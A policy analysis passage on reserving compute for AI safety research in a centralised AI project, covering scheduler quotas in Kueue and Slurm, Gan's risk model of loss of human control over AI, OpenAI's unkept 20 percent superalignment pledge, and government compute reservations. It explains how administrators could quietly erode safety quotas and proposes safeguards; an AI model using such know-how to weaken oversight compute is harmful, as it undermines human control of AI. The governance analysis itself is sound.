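Fixing a share early has some theoretical support. Gan tested constant shares chosen before anyone knows how well safety research will work, and found that committing early made outcomes only slightly worse unless the safety work also advanced capabilities. In the same model, when customers give up the compute, spending more of it on safety early is better because knowledge gained early reduces risk for longer. That conflicts with ptd's rising share. Gan's timing result assumes that customers supply the compute, so it doesn't transfer directly to a project with few customers, but learning early would still be an advantage.

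### The rule that reserved compute must publish

A company could meet a fixed safety share by relabelling capability research as safety research, because much research advances both. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell the two kinds apart, so it proposes requiring companies to publish the code and outputs from their reserved safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

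The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research. Companies would publish all results and all code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability advance was published. Once the rule was producing safety progress without too much capability progress, the minimum would rise to perhaps 25 percent. However, companies would keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it.

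In a centralised project this incentive would mostly disappear, because the project would have no domestic competitors to benefit from what it published and would refuse to publish anything that helped foreign ones. Circulating the results only inside the project would be worse, since the capability researchers would be among the first readers. The rule fits better in an international project that includes the main rivals, and the AI Futures Project favours more openness under an international agreement. It also describes an alternative that would suit a secret project, in which auditors check that the reserved compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights.

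### Who can change the settings

The safety teams' guarantee consists of a few settings, and whoever administers the scheduler can change them in minutes.

| Setting | What an administrator could do |
|---|---|
| Safety quota in Kueue | Lower it. Running jobs usually continue, so the safety teams may not notice until they submit new ones. |
| Reclaim rule in Kueue | Set it to "Never", so that safety jobs wait until borrowers finish. |
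| Stop policy in Kueue | Choose "Hold" to block new safety jobs, or "HoldAndDrain" to stop the running ones too. |
| Fair-share weight in Slurm | Reduce it, so that a team's unused share counts for less in the queue. |

Slurm's sample settings give fair-share a weight of 10,000, and waiting time and job size 1,000 each. Slurm multiplies each weight by a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the results to get a job's priority. Suppose a new safety test scores 0.9 for fair-share, 0 for waiting time and 0.04 for size, while a capability job scores 0.3, 1 and 0.8. Leaving out factors that are the same for both, the test has a priority of 9,040 and the capability job 4,800. If an administrator deletes one zero from the fair-share weight, the priorities become 940 and 2,100, and the capability job goes first.

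The safety team can lose access to its share without an administrator changing any settings. Kueue counts quota, not physical machines, so programs that run outside its control can fill the machines while the quota still appears to be available. Kafonek and Dorsey report that Kueue can then approve a job that never starts. To the safety team, this would look like a technical fault.

One reply is to keep the settings in a file and have a program apply an edit only after two people have signed it, one from the pool's operators and one from the safety teams. Runway already has a simpler automatic check, which blocks any deployment whose reservations add up to more than the cluster's capacity. Kafonek and Dorsey say it has prevented more incidents than any other single check. A similar program could reject any change that lowered the safety quota or turned off reclaim unless it had both signatures.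 In an emergency, one person might be able to override the program for a day, with notice to the board. Administrators who control the underlying machines could still bypass the program, and leaders could replace a safety representative who refused to sign.

Another reply is to keep logs that outsiders can read. Kueue's record of each preempted job would help, but the administrators also control the system that stores it, so the project should immediately copy every entry, and a record of every change to the settings, to storage they can't alter. Companies may soon provide some experience of outside scrutiny. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues for regular reports on compute use that auditors verify, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to let embedded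 outside evaluators monitor how the company allocates compute. In a secret project, the logs' readers would probably have to be auditors with security clearance who answered to the board or to member governments.

Logs can be used to detect lost compute only after the fact, and by then the safety teams may have gone without it for the week before a release. The project's charter could require leaders to return the lost accelerator-hours from the capability quota, perhaps at double the amount. Seizing machines to meet one deadline would then put the next at risk, but the returned hours would come too late for a test that should have delayed the release.

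## The case for leaving the split to the project's leaders

A dedicated cluster and a guaranteed share both require someone to decide, before the work begins, how much compute safety research should get. The alternative is to let the project's leaders reassign compute to whatever matters most at the time. Defenders of this approach doubt that anyone can foresee a project's needs. They also argue that safety and capability researchers often do the same work, and that a team with reserved compute will use some of it badly.

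### One pool for every use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs its machines this way. In the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, which Gan quotes, the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" (any part can stand in for any other) that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic spent years building software to assign jobs to different makes of chip at several cloud providers. The prospectus, which Anthropic wrote for investors, describes this practice but doesn't argue against reserving a share for safety.

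Anthropic's accounts show how quickly compute needs can change. Gan calculates from them that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the compute bill for those six months was $8.9 billion. Anthropic has also needed more compute than it had ordered, and it buys costlier short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. *Anthropic, Amended*, an advisory newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), puts that short-term spending at $5.0 billion for one quarter, nearly as much as all of Anthropic's compute cost in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to predict its needs well, and the drafters of a project's charter would have to predict further ahead with less information.

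Anthropic also tells investors that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that is poorly suited to the new ones. It means infrastructure built for the whole company, but a cluster dedicated to a safety team would carry the same risk. A cluster bought for thousands of small experiments might lack the fast network a large training run needs.

This kind of uncertainty is a better argument against separate hardware than against a guaranteed share, because a share can grow with the pool and the safety teams can still choose what to run on it. Anthropic's figures also show that compute moved away from paying customers, but not whether safety research gained any of it.

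Anthropic does not trust other companies' discretion over its own supply of compute either. According to Forlini, it warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it machines while competing with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". It is now arranging data centres of its own, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. A safety team that depends on a common pool could make the same complaint and ask for its own hardware. But a safety team and its leaders work for one organisation and share at least some of its aims, while Anthropic and its suppliers are rivals with different owners.

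### When safety work is also capability work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that would be rated highly. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on this method, and developers then adopted it because it made chatbots far more useful. If a project had reserved compute for safety at the time, someone would have had to decide whether these experiments counted as safety work. Leaders who divide the compute themselves can give some to such an experiment without having to classify it.

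Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a related case in a joint statement in May 2024, just after the leaders of the company's superalignment team resigned. The team had worked on controlling AI much more capable than people, and OpenAI had pledged it compute in 2023. Altman and Brockman wrote that nobody could imagine every future scenario, so the company needed "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". In such a loop, researchers find a fault in a model, the training team changes the training, and the researchers test the result. The faster they can repeat this, the more faults they can fix before release.

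OpenAI then moved the superalignment researchers into its main research arm. Several AI safety experts told The Information, a technology news site, that the separation might have been a mistake, partly because it could create "an us-versus-them dynamic". A merger could help in several ways. A safety researcher who works beside the training team hears about a change to the training data when somebody proposes it, before the model is finished. The researcher can use the same code, and can sometimes add an experiment to a run the training team had already planned, which uses very little extra compute. Capability researchers who understand the safety work may also be more willing to give up machines for it.

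The Information also gave reasons to doubt that OpenAI's new structure would give safety enough weight. The structure appeared to concentrate more power under Altman, and the board's new safety committee consisted of Altman and three other directors, who together made up half the board. A merger would also make evaluators more dependent on the people they check.

A project can merge its safety and training teams and still guarantee compute for safety work, so these arguments don't settle who should control the machines. A safety researcher could sit with the training team and submit jobs to a protected queue. A tight feedback loop requires the newest checkpoint, shared code and a prompt start for each test. A separate cluster could make it harder to get the checkpoint and share code, but a guaranteed share of common machines wouldn't. The guaranteed share would also make a prompt start more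 certain than relying on a leader's goodwill would.

### Whether reserved compute goes to waste

If leaders judge every request, a safety team has to show that its experiment is worth more than whatever else the machines could do. A team with a quota can skip that comparison. It may run a weak experiment because the machines are available, or keep them busy so that nobody cuts its quota next year, as users at the search company did by running pointless loops. Lending out idle machines doesn't stop a team from filling its quota with low-value work.

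The benefit of extra safety compute probably shrinks as the amount grows. Gan assumes that half of what safety researchers learn needs no compute of its own and that the other half grows with the square root of their share. Raising that share from 5 to 10 percent then speeds up learning by 21 percent of the original rate. Going from 10 to 15 percent adds another 16 percent of that rate, and going from 15 to 20 adds 13.

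But returns to capability research diminish in Gan's model too. At the illustrative split, another five percentage points of compute could produce about 5 percent faster progress on capabilities or 21 percent faster learning about safety. These percentages measure different things, so somebody has to judge how much each matters. Still, they show that a team's least useful experiments can add little even if the team has no reserved share of compute. The capability researchers have ten times as much compute, so they may well be running more of the pool's least useful jobs.

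To remove weak experiments, leaders would also need to know what each kind of work achieves with the compute it uses. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it plans and assesses its compute pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An organisation that does this may divide its compute wisely, but it would have trouble showing that.

### How Gan models the division of compute

Defenders of discretion also believe that committing early has a drawback, because a leader who waits will know more. Gan's model can test part of this belief. In it, a regulator divides a single AI company's compute to minimise the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Because it has only one developer, the model resembles a centralised project more closely than most evidence from competing companies does.

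The company puts a share x of its compute into capability research, s into safety research and i into serving customers, so

x + s + i = 1.

In the reference case the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Capability, F, starts at 0, when AI can automate coding, and ends at 1, when AI outperforms the best human experts. In the reference case this takes 18 months. The pace of progress is

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε.

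K is the company's total compute, so xK is the amount that goes to capability research. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, so the pace scales with the square root of compute. The factor φ(F) grows tenfold over the period because better models speed up the research. A company that halved its capability share would finish only 4.1 months late, because compute keeps doubling and the slower company would have more machines by the time it reached the later stages. If compute didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months.

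Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month if none has yet happened, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

The function h is the danger of operating a model with capability F for a month, and k is the danger of each further step in capability. Knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. With Gan's figures, eight months of safety research at the reference share halve all later hazard. The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the reference case H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent.

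The regulator has to respect two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period, which is about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than a year late, because a rival might overtake the company. The table shows the best results Gan found when all the extra compute comes from customers and capability research stays at 50 percent.

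| How the safety share changes | Safety share of all compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One change | 25.8% until F reaches 0.3, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Up to twelve levels | More than a third at first, falling to 5% when F reaches 0.5 | 51.0% |

Early safety spending gives the project longer to use what researchers learn. Customers also lose less at the start, because there is less compute and the models are worse. "Early" here means at low capability. Progress accelerates so much that F doesn't reach 0.3 until about month 12 or 0.5 until about month 15, so safety keeps its larger share for most of the 18 months.

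A constant share thus leaves the probability almost seven points higher than the best schedule does. This counts against a charter that promises the same percentage forever, but it gives leaders no reason to leave the schedule open, because the regulator can write the whole schedule in advance. A rule that changes the share only once achieves more than four-fifths of the improvement, and a charter could state it in one sentence, such as "a quarter of compute until this milestone, then a twentieth".

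The probabilities follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also used that example to set how productive safety research is, by assuming that a year's pause at the start would cut the probability to 40 percent. The best schedule lowers a starting probability of 25 percent to 14 percent, and one of 5 percent to 2.6 percent. The same schedule roughly halves the risk in these lower cases, but the reduction in percentage points depends almost entirely on the starting probability.

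### Committing before anyone knows how well safety research works

To measure how much a regulator loses by not knowing how safety research will turn out, Gan considers 13 versions. In some, safety research is much less productive, or what researchers learn from weaker models gives less protection against stronger ones. In others, the danger continues after the 18 months. In three, safety research also advances capability, with each unit of safety compute counting as a fifth of a unit of capability research. The regulator must choose one constant split that stays within the limits in every version. Gan then compares the result with the best constant split for a regulator who knows which version is true.

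In the ten versions where safety research doesn't advance capability, not knowing raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at the 11.5 percent budget, and by at most 0.28 points at the larger budgets Gan tried. Where safety research does advance capability, not knowing raises it by as much as 5.9 points.

The larger figure supports the defenders of discretion, who say that safety and capability research overlap, less than it first seems to. The fixed rule does badly in cases of overlap because it gives safety too little compute. When safety research also advances capability, better models arrive sooner and customers lose less than the regulator had allowed for. A regulator who had known this would have given safety more compute. A guaranteed minimum would let leaders do the same once they found out, so overlap is a reason to set a minimum without a maximum.

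Gan's result doesn't answer the complaint about waste, though. In one version, where safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the reference case, raising its share from 5 to 14.5 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent. Yet having committed counts as no loss, because the regulator cares only about avoiding catastrophe and would spend everything the limits allowed even with full knowledge. A project leader who also wanted cures for diseases, or a lead over a foreign rival, might well want the machines back.

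A centralised project might also have few customers to take compute from. Gan doesn't report that case, but the equations are easy to apply to it. Suppose the project gives 95 percent of its compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety, takes 18 months and faces the same 75 percent risk. If it moves 20 percentage points from capability to safety and the other assumptions stay the same, it finishes about six weeks later and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 41 percent. The slower pace itself helps a little, because safety researchers have longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives. As before, the size of the benefit depends on how productive safety research is.

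### Leaders who would break the rule

Gan assumes that everyone can observe how the company uses its compute, that the regulator can enforce the shares, and that the company has no aims of its own. The company therefore carries out whatever split the regulator chooses, and the model compares a fixed rule with an ideal decision-maker who knows the truth and acts on it. Real leaders face deadlines and may later abandon their own plans. The model leaves out the problems that a commitment would prevent, so it can only show what is lost by committing to a fixed split.

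Gan's figures give a rough idea of what is missing. In the version that differs from the reference case only in that safety research also advances capability, the fixed rule leaves the probability of catastrophe at 58.7 percent. An ideal decision-maker would reduce it to 53.2 percent, while leaders who never raised safety above its 5 percent share would leave it at 75 percent. If leaders with discretion will either choose ideally or do nothing, the fixed rule is safer on average when the chance that they do nothing is greater than one in four. Where safety research doesn't advance capability, the rule comes so close to the ideal result that even a small chance is enough. The threshold would change with other assumed risks, but anyone who prefers discretion has to estimate how leaders will behave in a shortage.

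The model also leaves out the effect of expectations, on which Kydland and Prescott's argument depends. Its safety researchers learn at a rate that depends on the compute they have now, so their trust in the leaders to let them keep it has no effect. In a real project, distrust would make the leaders' discretion harmful even in years when they took no compute away from safety.

The model also leaves out shortages. Compute grows smoothly, and a training run and an urgent test never need the same machines in the same week. Safety compute in the model only produces knowledge, so it doesn't include tests before release or monitoring. Gan places three-quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability range, which the company crosses in the last three months. The best schedule has already cut safety's share to 5 percent by then, because new knowledge would have little time to be useful.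 But a real project would have its most capable models to test and monitor in those months. If it copied this early-spending schedule, it would need to provide compute for its evaluators separately.

Defenders of discretion can answer that leaders behave better when someone can remove them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and know about fields such as AI safety and national security. A company formed by the co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. In a centralised project, member governments could appoint trustees with similar powers over its board.

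Such trustees could deal with leaders who neglected safety for years, but they would be much less help to an evaluator who lost access to 4,000 accelerators in the week before a release. They could hardly dismiss a board over one delayed test, and they might never hear about the delay if the project assessed only its total compute.

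## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI's 2023 promise is the best-documented case of a frontier developer pledging compute to safety. OpenAI described the compute in some places as being for the field of superintelligence alignment and in others as being for its own Superalignment team. The team lasted ten months. People who worked with it say it got a small fraction of the compute they had expected, though OpenAI never withdrew the promise.

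### Two sentences in one announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named the team's leaders as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of compute, and solve the main technical problems within four years.

In the opening paragraph of its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it promised the same 20 percent "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its main bet on basic research but expected many teams to contribute. The opening alone implies that the compute was for the team, but under the later sentence OpenAI could give much of it to other people working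 on the same problem.

Leike was pleased with the amount. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes his tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

The words "to date" limited the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post left them out and wrote of "the compute power it has secured over the next four years", which could mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would buy until 2027. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, the New Yorker later valued the pledged compute at potentially more than a billion dollars. In *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren*, US Senator Elizabeth Warren lists later commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. A fifth of those two purchases would be $110 billion.

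### What 20 percent could mean

Kahn's 2024 Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* drew on half a dozen people who knew the team's work. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 accelerators by July 2023 (an invented number). If the promise covered machines, the team would have 20,000 of them for all four years. If it covered a fixed amount of processing time, such as one year's work by all the machines, the team would have a fifth of that time, which OpenAI could spread evenly or hold back.

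| Reading | Accelerators in each of years 1 to 3 | Accelerators in year 4 | Total accelerator-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent each year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 percent each year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

OpenAI had some reason to provide most of the compute late, because the plan needed vast amounts only once the automated researcher existed. But to get that far, the team had to develop a training method, check the resulting model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests would catch them. The team could do much less of this with 1,000 accelerators than with 20,000.

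Waiting also makes a promise with a fixed base easier to keep. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, the 100,000 accelerators would have become 6.4 million by the start of the fourth year. The 17,000 still owed would then be less than 0.3 percent of the total. They would also be less useful to the team, which would have much larger models to study. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to keep its promise if the last reading is right.

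### How OpenAI divided its compute

According to Kahn's sources, the team's compute came from OpenAI's regular budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers with new projects could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. Leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests, the sources said, although the team's total compute never came close to 20 percent. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

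Without a written schedule, none of the sixteen quarterly budgets over four years has to include a set amount of the promised compute. Leaders can give the team little each quarter, sincerely intending to make it up later, so the promise can fail without anyone deciding to break it.

Researchers had to decide early whether to trust the promise. The announcement invited successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch fields. Leike later told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool", as thezvi quotes him. Once people had joined or stayed, OpenAI had less to gain from delivering the compute. Kydland and Prescott described this kind of incentive, whether or not anyone at OpenAI thought of it that way.

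In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work at the company. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute then got worse, because it had lost the only member with enough political capital to argue for its allocation. One source said the problems had existed from the start. The majority's account implies that the team's compute depended on one person's standing, while the other implies that even a co-founder who sat on the board could not get the team what OpenAI had promised. In either case, a safety team would be unwise to rely on its director's influence.

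The team published some work, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team, which had about 25 members. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, so readers can't judge their motives. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name, and it is hard to doubt that the team was short of compute.

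### One or two percent, on old machines

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the team had received between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. In the passage that thezvi quotes, a researcher on the team adds that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Tech Brew's summary goes further than the researcher and says all of it was on the oldest hardware. The detail about hardware also appears to come from only one person. Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better machines for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

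These percentages are hard to compare with the pledge because they seem to refer to all the compute OpenAI had at the time, while the pledge covered what it had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had doubled in between, 1 to 2 percent of the new total would equal 2 to 4 percent of the old one. For the team's share to equal even 5 percent of the old total, the new total would have to be two and a half to five times as large. But if the four people were counting chips, and the team's old chips were a third as fast as the rest, 2 percent of the chips would provide only about 0.7 percent of the processing capacity.

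The New Yorker also reported that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If so, at least one senior leader thought the plan had been unsound from the beginning. A rule that protected the team's machines in a shortage would have come too late to fix that. OpenAI would have had to check that it could spare the machines before announcing the figure.

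### What OpenAI later said it had promised

In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it was dedicating (*Letter to OpenAI*, published by Senator Schatz's office). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The reported reply did not give a figure for the first year.

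Altman described the promise even more broadly, writing in a post that NDTV reproduces that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI is right that the 2023 announcement allowed for several teams, but the promise was for superintelligence alignment. OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT, misuse and disinformation. Under Altman's wording, all of that work could count towards the 20 percent, and so could the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026. This monitoring adds about a fifth to the compute needed for the work it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI could then meet the target without using any compute for research into controlling superhuman AI.

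Altman has also defended changing his commitments in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him as saying that some people want a leader who never changes course, but that things in AI change extremely quickly. That could be a good reason to revise a percentage, and revising it openly would give researchers a new figure to plan around.

Some of the people involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, but their reported testimony doesn't settle what happened to the 20 percent. Sutskever testified that the team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, agreed under cross-examination that commercial products needed computing power, and said it was "not necessarily needed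 to achieve the mission", as Piedmont Exedra reports. The case concerned OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the defence argued partly that Musk had sued too late. The verdict for OpenAI therefore doesn't show whether the company kept its promise on compute.

### What a cluster or a quota would have changed

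As far as the published accounts show, OpenAI did not give the team control of any machines or a share of compute that a scheduler enforced. The failure of its pledge is therefore not evidence that either arrangement would fail.

To set up a dedicated cluster, OpenAI would have had to name the machines in the summer of 2023. If it couldn't spare a fifth of its compute, the team would have found out within weeks, before planning much work around it. After that, leaders could have reduced the team's compute only by taking machines back, not by refusing requests. But leaders who choose which machines to hand over have a reason to choose the ones other teams want least, a risk suggested by the report about the oldest cluster. A right to refuse reassignment protects the team little if nobody else wants its machines, so the agreement would have to specify the types of chip as well as the number.

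A guaranteed share would have required someone to enter a quota in the scheduler, and therefore to choose between 20,000, 5,000 and 1,000 accelerators. The team could then have used accelerators up to that quota without flex requests or a powerful ally in budget meetings. Twenty-five people could hardly have kept 20,000 accelerators busy at once, or 800 each, but other teams could have borrowed the idle ones. The refused requests suggest that the team could have used more than it received, though perhaps not the full amount. Still, a leader who considered the promise unrealistic could have set a very low quota, or none.

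In practice, OpenAI's leaders allocated compute at their own discretion, despite the public promise of 20 percent. They may have divided it well, since outsiders don't know which experiments they refused or what ran on the machines instead. But the promise led researchers to expect compute that they didn't get. If OpenAI had promised nothing and given the team the same 1 or 2 percent, the researchers could have planned smaller projects from the start or worked elsewhere.

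### From one company to a single project

Some of what went wrong at OpenAI had little to do with competition. A centralised project could also promise a percentage without defining it, divide its compute every quarter and leave the safety team dependent on one senior ally. Its founders could avoid much of this with a more exact promise, for example that the alignment team may use 10 percent of the project's accelerators of every type, in every quarter, starting on a given date. That wording specifies who gets the compute, what the percentage is a share of and when it applies, all of which people later disputed or found unclear in OpenAI's pledge.

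OpenAI's experience is a poor guide to how strongly a single project's leaders would be tempted to break a similar promise. OpenAI faced pressure from customers and commercial rivals, while a single project would face it mainly from foreign competitors and government deadlines, and nobody knows which would be stronger. It is also unusual for a head of safety to lose influence as Sutskever did, after voting to fire the chief executive. And one broken promise can't show how often such promises fail, particularly since reporters are more likely to write about a team that lost its compute than one that received it.

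Outsiders learned about the shortage within a year because Leike could resign and complain publicly, and his colleagues could talk to reporters, although some thought they might lose their equity for it. Staff in a secret national project might be prosecuted for the same disclosures, so its leaders could fall equally short of their promise for years before outsiders found out.

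## How public programmes reserve computing

Governments have reserved computers for particular work for decades, and those reservations have faced budget cuts, emergencies and changes of minister. The US Department of Energy keeps some machines for nuclear weapons work and divides others among open research programmes. The US National Weather Service pays for a second forecasting computer in case the first fails. Britain has promised its AI Security Institute a claim on national research machines that thousands of other people use. None of these bodies builds frontier AI, so the comparison with a centralised project is limited.

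### Weapons computers and science computers

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992. Since then the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the weapons, has relied on simulations and laboratory experiments to judge whether ageing warheads still work. The NNSA's three weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, share its largest computers. El Capitan at Livermore, which has about 44,500 accelerators, became the fastest publicly ranked computer in the world in November 2024.

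The department's Office of Science runs other large machines for open research, including Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It gives about 60 percent of each year's computing time on them to INCITE, a yearly competition open to researchers in any field. Another 20 to 30 percent goes to ALCC, which serves the department's own priorities, and each centre's director hands out the rest. A project that wins an award gets a set number of hours, but its jobs still wait in the queue, so the award doesn't entitle it to start a large job on a given day.

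The COVID-19 pandemic tested both arrangements. In early 2020 two Oak Ridge researchers used time from the director's share of Summit, then the centre's main machine, to screen more than 8,000 chemical compounds for any that might stop the virus from infecting cells, and picked out 77. That March the White House announced a consortium through which government laboratories, universities and companies offered computing to COVID-19 researchers. Livermore offered unclassified machines such as Lassen, while Sierra, Lassen's larger relative and then the laboratory's main weapons computer, stayed on weapons work.

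The director's share let Oak Ridge respond within weeks without taking hours from projects that had already won them. A centralised AI project could do the same by leaving perhaps a tenth of its accelerators unallocated. If it allocated all of them, its leaders would have to take some back in the first emergency, and they might find it easiest to take them from the safety teams.

Sierra's protection from reassignment is harder to copy. It ran on a classified network, and outside scientists couldn't have used it without a long and costly move to an open one. In a centralised project, capability researchers would probably have the same clearance as the safety teams, so the project could reassign a safety cluster to them in an afternoon. Some machines have moved towards weapons work. Livermore ran open research on El Capitan for some months before moving it to the classified network, as planned.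 Los Alamos did the same with Venado, a smaller machine installed in 2024, and the three weapons laboratories now use it to run OpenAI's models.

Secrecy also limits lending, because only the weapons laboratories can use spare time on a classified machine. On the open machines, researchers ask for more time than the centres have, so somebody is nearly always waiting.

Livermore has replaced its main weapons computer about every six years, with Sequoia in 2012, Sierra in 2018 and El Capitan in 2024. It plans each successor while the old machine is still working, and Congress pays for it through the weapons budget. This has kept the laboratory near the front of supercomputing, but a six-year cycle would be much too slow for a frontier AI project. If the project's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, it would double twelve times in six years. A safety cluster that started with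 a tenth of the project's compute and was never upgraded would then have about 0.002 percent of it.

### A second computer for the weather

The National Weather Service has two nearly identical forecasting computers, Dogwood in Virginia and Cactus in Arizona. After an upgrade in August 2023, each could do about 14.5 quadrillion calculations a second. One produces the forecasts and the other is kept ready to take over. In 1999, a fire disabled the service's main forecasting computer in Maryland, and it had to rely on smaller machines and help from other centres until a replacement was ready.

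While the main machine is working, the service's own developers use the backup to build and test the next versions of its forecasting models. If the main machine fails, they have to give up the backup almost at once. The main global model runs four times a day, and a more detailed one for the United States runs every hour, so a changeover that took longer than an hour would delay at least one forecast. The service also swaps the two machines for maintenance, so developers are used to having their computing jobs interrupted, and the staff who make the switch get regular practice.

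A centralised project could treat monitoring in the same way. Capability researchers, like the developers, could use the spare machines every day, provided their jobs stopped if the monitoring system needed the machines. The project should also rehearse this switch, because a procedure for reclaiming machines that nobody has used for a year may fail when an evaluator needs it, or take so long that a leader decides the test can wait.

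Keeping a backup means that forecasting can use no more than half of the pair's total capacity. Developers can use some of the rest, but only because their work can be stopped and restarted. The weather service also has other computers for longer research, so its scientists don't depend entirely on the backup.

A contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, owns and runs both machines for the service under an eight-year contract with a two-year option, worth up to $505 million. Grossman and Hart would expect the owner of an asset to decide whatever the contract leaves out. This contract can leave out less than most because the service finds out within hours whether a forecast arrived on time. A safety team could write a similar contract for monitoring, but it would have much more trouble writing one for alignment research, where nobody can say beforehand which results are due or when.

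### Britain's promise of priority

In November 2023 the UK government gave its Frontier AI Taskforce priority access to two new research computers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading companies' models, often before release. The two computers formed the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which academics and small companies can also apply to use.

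For the first two years, the published terms did not explain what priority meant. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the grant that paid for Isambard-AI, lists AI safety research first among the machine's purposes and names the taskforce as a user, but specifies neither a share of the machine nor a place in the queue. The university's *Schedule 4* describes about 5,300 accelerators, funded until December 2029, and says they should support research on "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". A slide from the *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024) lists the institute separately from the ordinary application schemes but also gives no figure.

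The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) made the promise firmer by guaranteeing AISI a dedicated track, which is a portion of the pool outside the ordinary competitions. AISI decides what to run on it, because it has to "operate independently, flexibly, and at scale". The roadmap doesn't say how large the track is, so the public can't check the amount. AISI's right to the track is still well defined, unlike the percentage that OpenAI's safety team had.

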